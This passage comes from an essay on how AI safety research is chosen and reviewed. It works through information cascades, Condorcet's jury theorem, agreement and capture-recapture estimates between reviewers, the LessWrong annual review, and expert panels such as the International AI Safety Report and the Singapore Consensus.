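Bikhchandani and colleagues explain this with three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Suppose they are donors who decide one after another whether to fund a research agenda that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each studies the agenda privately and forms an impression that has a 70% chance of being right.

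Ann has nobody to copy, so she follows her impression. If she donates, Bob can infer that her impression was favourable. If his is favourable too, he donates, and if it isn't, the two impressions cancel out and he tosses a coin. If he donates, Carol knows that Ann's impression was favourable and that Bob's probably was. That is enough to outweigh an unfavourable impression of her own, so she donates either way. The fourth donor therefore learns nothing from her donation and is in the same position as she was. A hundred donors could back the agenda because of Ann's impression and a coin toss.

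The chance of a wrong cascade is easy to work out. If Ann is right, Bob makes the same choice with probability 0.7 + 0.3 ÷ 2 = 0.85. If she is wrong, he joins her with probability 0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 2 = 0.65. So:

P(both right) = 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595

P(both wrong) = 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195

Otherwise their choices differ and cancel out, and Carol starts again as if she were first. The chance that the eventual cascade is right is therefore:

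0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195) ≈ 0.75

No matter how many donors join in, they will be right about 75% of the time, which is hardly better than Ann alone. If they could see one another's impressions as well as the donations, the evidence would accumulate and they would eventually settle on the right answer.

Reviewers therefore have a practical reason to explain their picks. If readers know that a paper made the highlights because of one clever experiment, they can change their minds when the experiment fails to replicate. Without an explanation, they can only count how many lists the paper is on. Reviewers can also protect readers by hiding their verdict at first, as Larks did when he put his donation decision in code.

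Experiments suggest that real people are often more stubborn than Carol. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) cites a meta-study of these experiments, in which participants followed their own information more often than was good for them. This somewhat supports Shah's view that the risk was small. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) points out that stubborn people also help those who come later, because their choices reveal what they privately know.

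However, *Learning Through Imitation* also describes a game in which participants moved four at a time and misread earlier choices so badly that they would have done much better by ignoring them. Players in a game like this can easily mistake four people who copied the same earlier player for four independent sources of evidence. Someone who sees four blog posts praising an alignment paper can make the same mistake if all four bloggers found the paper in the same newsletter.

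A cascade in AI safety funding would be hard to document, since donors seldom record what they thought before they learned what others were doing. Cascades are also fragile, because donors who know how little evidence one rests on may reverse course after a single new public result. But a sudden change of opinion doesn't prove there was a cascade. The DeepMind team, for example, gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after running the comparison itself.

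### Eleven readers and one reviewer

Even without a cascade, a group loses some of the benefit of its size when its members stop judging for themselves. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out why in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, his theorem concerns people who vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If each person has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows.

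Suppose eleven people independently judge whether an agenda is promising, and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right if at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*), for *k* from 6 to 11 ≈ 0.92

Here C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from eleven. Suppose a reviewer is right 80% of the time and all eleven readers adopt the reviewer's verdict. Each reader's accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but the majority's accuracy falls from 92% to 80% because all eleven votes now depend on one person's judgment. Readers who sensibly defer to someone better informed can therefore leave the group worse informed.

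Defenders of expert reviews can reply that hardly any real group of readers is like Condorcet's, because readers seldom have time to read the papers. If a quick skim makes each reader right only 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time, and readers would do better to follow the reviewer. Following the majority and following the reviewer are equally accurate when each reader is right about 62% of the time.

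Readers are seldom independent either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and methods. Suppose the published evidence misleads people about one agenda in five. Each reader is right about 80% of the ordinary agendas but only 30% of the misleading ones, which still averages 70%. The majority will almost always be right about the ordinary agendas and will usually be wrong about the others:

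0.8 × 0.988 + 0.2 × 0.078 ≈ 0.81

| How the eleven readers judge | Each reader right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, after reading the papers | 70% | 92% |
| Independently, after a quick skim | 60% | 75% |
| After reading the papers, with misleading evidence on one agenda in five | 70% | 81% |
| By adopting one reviewer's verdict | 80% | 80% |

The reply is strong enough that nobody should quote the 92% as if it described real readers. But it assumes the reviewer is 80% accurate, and there is little evidence that anyone judges an agenda's long-term prospects that accurately. The reviewer also reads the same misleading papers as everyone else.

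Readers can give a reviewer's opinion some weight without always following it. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives an example of two voters and an opinion leader who is right 80% of the time. At first, each voter is right 55% of the time and agrees with the leader 53% of the time, as chance would predict. When the voters lean slightly towards the leader and agree with the leader 60% of the time, each is right 60% of the time, but one being right still doesn't make the other more likely to be right. If the same were true of eleven readers, their majority would be right 75% of the time instead of 63%.

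Estlund chose the numbers to show that this is possible, and two voters who always follow the same fallible leader lose their independence. Still, readers could try to get some of the benefit by trusting a reviewer on most papers and reading a few closely, preferably not the same few as everybody else.

### What the safeguards cost

Reviewers can make their choices easier to contest in several ways, and most of these are cheap.

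| Safeguard | What it lets a reader do | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | Tell a deliberate exclusion from an oversight | A few hours' work, and authors may write to fit the criteria |
| Published candidates and exclusions | See what the reviewer passed over | Perhaps a minute per work, and some hurt feelings |
| Declared interests | Discount particular verdicts | The reviewer's privacy |
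| Opinion kept apart from description | Use the facts without accepting the views | Longer entries |
| Public correction | Learn what was wrong and when it changed | Someone has to maintain the page |
| A second reviewer | See which choices depend on the person | Up to twice the work |
| Later re-evaluation | See which choices lasted | Many people's time, and a wait of a year or more |

Stated criteria help only if they exclude something. A reader can dispute "no work on security", but "relevant to alignment" is too vague to dispute. Criteria can also be too exact. If a popular review includes every paper with "AI safety" in the abstract, authors will soon add the words to theirs.

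Publishing a list of rejected papers could embarrass a student whose first paper is on it. The Shallow Review team avoided this by publishing its candidates without verdicts. But a reader who compares the candidates with the papers included in the review will find some 2,500 unexplained rejections, too many to argue about. A short code for each, such as "off topic", "found too late" or "unconvinced by the evidence", would take seconds to add and make the list much more useful. A reviewer worried about the student could merge "unconvinced by the evidence" with a neutral code, but this would hide the judgments an experienced reader might want to challenge.

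Declared interests are most useful beside the entries they affect, where Mowshowitz puts his. Excluding everyone with a conflict would be worse than requiring disclosure, because in a field this small it might leave only people who don't know the subject.

Separating opinion from description doesn't address omissions, because choosing which papers to describe is itself a matter of opinion. Public correction can miss omissions too. Authors have a strong motive to correct what a reviewer writes about them, but nobody will point out a paper that the reviewer and all the readers have missed. Reviewers could encourage corrections by paying a small reward for each confirmed error or omission, and they should log corrections so that the next edition doesn't repeat the mistakes.

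### What a second reviewer reveals

A second reviewer can show how far a selection depends on the person making it, even if neither reviewer can explain their choices. In a hypothetical example, two reviewers separately go through the same 300 candidate papers. The first picks 60, the second picks 50, and 20 papers are on both lists.

| | Second reviewer picked | Second reviewer left out | Total |
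|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer picked | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| First reviewer left out | 30 | 210 | 240 |
| Total | 50 | 250 | 300 |

The reviewers agree about 230 of the 300 papers, or 77%. That sounds good, but they left out most of the papers, so they would often agree by chance. If they had picked at random at the same rates, they would have agreed this often:

(60/300 × 50/300) + (240/300 × 250/300) = 0.70

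Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.767 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two NeurIPS committees of 2021 had a kappa of about 0.34 by the same formula. A reader told that the kappa was 0.22 would know that another competent person might have produced a very different list.

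The overlap also gives a rough idea of how much both reviewers missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Here the second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 60 papers, or a third. If the second reviewer was equally likely to find any relevant paper, then those 50 picks are about a third of all the relevant papers:

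estimated total = (60 × 50) ÷ 20 = 150

Together the reviewers found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different papers, so the estimate implies that both missed about 60 more. A reader of either list alone could not know this.

The estimate is probably too low if the reviewers rely on the same sources or cues. Suppose there are 200 relevant papers, half by well-known researchers and half by unknown ones. The first reviewer picks 50 of the well-known papers and 10 of the others, and the second picks 40 and 10. Even if they choose independently within each group, they will share about 20 well-known papers and one other. The formula then gives (60 × 50) ÷ 21, or about 143 relevant papers, which is 57 too few. The reviewers' shared preference for familiar names increased the overlap between their lists, which made their search look more thorough than it was. The estimate also excludes any relevant papers that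 were not among the 300 candidates.

The estimate can also be too high. If each reviewer picked ten irrelevant papers that the other did not, removing them lowers the estimate to (50 × 40) ÷ 20 = 100. If the reviewers mean different things by "relevant", there is no single total to estimate, so they should compare their criteria before relying on the result.

The best second reviewer is therefore a competent person who reads different things from the first. Reviewing 300 candidates at five minutes per paper would take that person 25 hours. A random sample of 60 would take five hours and give a less precise kappa, but it could still show an editor that the selection mostly reflected one person's taste.

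### Looking back after a year

LessWrong holds an annual review to try to correct first impressions of posts. It compares the process to peer review, except that it takes place one to two years after publication, when the initial excitement has faded. *Alignment Forum* posts and many other writings on AI safety appear on the site, so the review covers some of the field's important work.

*Are we full of bullshit?*, the post announcing the review of posts from 2024, describes three phases. Users first nominate posts by voting for them, and a post needs at least two positive votes to continue. They then have a month to review the remaining posts. Finally, they vote on posts that have at least one review. Each voter has 500 points, and stronger votes use disproportionately more of them. A vote of strength 1 uses one point, strength 4 uses 10 and strength 9 uses 45. A voter could cast eleven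 of the strongest votes or a larger number of weaker ones.

According to *Voting Results for the 2024 Review*, the numbers shrank as follows:

| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| Written in 2024 | 4,826 |
| Nominated | 671 |
| With at least one review and a positive vote total | 196 |
| Chosen for the "Best of LessWrong" | 50 |

*The 2023 LessWrong Review* asked people to spend about 30 minutes on the nomination vote and write two short reviews. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. If each voter spent only the half-hour, they would have put in about 180 hours in total. A newsletter writer working alone couldn't put that much time into every old issue.

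The process usefully preserves dissent. If a critical review gets at least ten points from other users, the site shows it whenever it features the winning post. One of the leading candidates in the previous round was about AI control, and readers who skim the list of winners also see an objection to it by a user named John, so they can tell that the post was influential and that an informed person disagreed.

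The review is less good at finding mistakes. One commenter objected that it doesn't really try to prove popular posts wrong, and suggested an "anti-review" of posts that people had loved but that turned out to be false or confused. Someone replied that readers could compare a post's original popularity with its result in the review. That would show which posts had gone out of favour, but not whether they were wrong or just no longer interesting.

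The rules can discourage criticism. A post with no reviews doesn't reach the final vote, so the first person to write a critical review helps it get there. A critic could wait until someone else had written a favourable review, but few people would bother. The commenter who noticed this proposed that critical reviews shouldn't count towards the requirement. Another participant pointed out that any review also puts the post back on the front page, where people who liked it may see it and vote for it.

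Established users have more influence as well. The site weights each ballot by the user's voting power, and one commenter worried that only very active users would have read enough to spend all 500 points. If the same people made a post popular, their later approval is weak evidence that it was right. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* praises Vanessa Kosoy for having a coherent outlook and reviewing posts that other reviewers tended not to focus on. By the logic of capture-recapture, such a reviewer may be as useful as several who all review the most popular posts.

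The announcement acknowledges that even when researchers can easily repeat a machine-learning experiment, it is often unclear what the result implies about the dangers that motivated the work. Waiting a year won't remove this difficulty.

### Panels with named members

Governments and research institutions have mostly dealt with the dangers of a single selector by appointing panels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, chairs the project. More than 30 writers drafted the text, and outside specialists read early versions. Senior advisers, civil society groups, companies and a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then commented on a combined draft.

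The panel for the *International AI Safety Report* could give technical feedback but had no veto, and the writers had full discretion over the content. Readers can look up the people involved on the UK government's pages for the report, which list Canada's chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, for example. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which have obvious interests in how the report describes them. Bengio and colleagues name these companies but don't show beside each passage which comments changed it.

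The 2026 edition states that it concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops several subjects from the previous edition, including bias, privacy and copyright. People who think this was a mistake can say so, which they couldn't do if a newsletter had gradually stopped covering these subjects without announcing it.

The Singapore Consensus is closer to a review of research because it sets out priorities for technical work on AI safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) began as a draft by an eight-member committee. The draft went to everyone attending a conference, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and was revised over several rounds of comments. A similar process, with a committee of 14 and participants from 13 countries, produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*.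 Both editions aim to present points of broad consensus, and both name their contributors. The account of the 2026 process mentions no vote or record of dissent.

These panels are less independent of each other than their long member lists suggest. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the Singapore steering committee, as do three of the report's senior advisers: Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Stephen Casper, who made the predictions about sparse autoencoders, was a lead writer in Singapore and wrote for the report. The Singapore documents also draw directly on the report. A priority that appears in both should therefore not count as two separate findings.

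Stricter membership rules would help with some conflicts of interest. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that a United Nations expert committee exclude people with direct ties to industry or government and take open nominations. In alignment, such a rule would exclude many of the people who know the most capable models best, because they work for the companies that build them. The proposal would keep industry in an advisory role.

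Discussion within a panel can correct individual mistakes. In *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024) built a mathematical model of groups that talk before they vote, and found that talking usually helps. Members learn things that only one of them knew, and can combine pieces of evidence that mean little separately. But there are four exceptions in which talking makes the majority less accurate, always because it adds to the excess weight the group already gives to evidence that many members share. A panel whose members have all read the same well-known papers should take that possibility seriously.

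Defenders of expert reviews worry instead that a panel looking for agreement will remove the sharp judgments that make a review worth reading. If each of 14 committee members has an independent 10% chance of objecting strongly to a sentence, the chance that nobody objects is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%. Neither process requires unanimity, but a sentence that calls somebody's agenda a dead end is especially likely to meet an objection when that person is present.

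The 2026 Singapore Consensus fits this expectation only partly. It does make substantial judgments. It warns bluntly that a major AI-assisted biological attack may be possible within months or years, and that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. It also added a fourth main area of research, societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand failures and misuse of AI, because prevention had left gaps. But its summary sets out priorities in seven areas of policy, from cyberattacks to mental health, without ranking them or identifying what a funder should stop paying for. A donor with money for one project would get more help from Larks's most opinionated reviews.

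Some of the lost sharpness may not matter, given how poorly experts predicted which of two research ideas would work. A panel could also record its disagreements. Under the UK government's procedures notice for the *International AI Safety Report* (2024), the report should explain where and why experts disagree, and it can note dissenting views when differences remain. A panel on alignment research could go further by asking each member to rate every agenda privately before and after the discussion, and publishing both sets of ratings with a sentence of explanation. Readers could then distinguish an agenda that eight members considered hopeless and two considered the best in the field from one that all ten considered fairly good. Some members would refuse to put their names to a low rating of a colleague's work. The panel could publish those ratings without names, but readers then couldn't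 check them for conflicts of interest.
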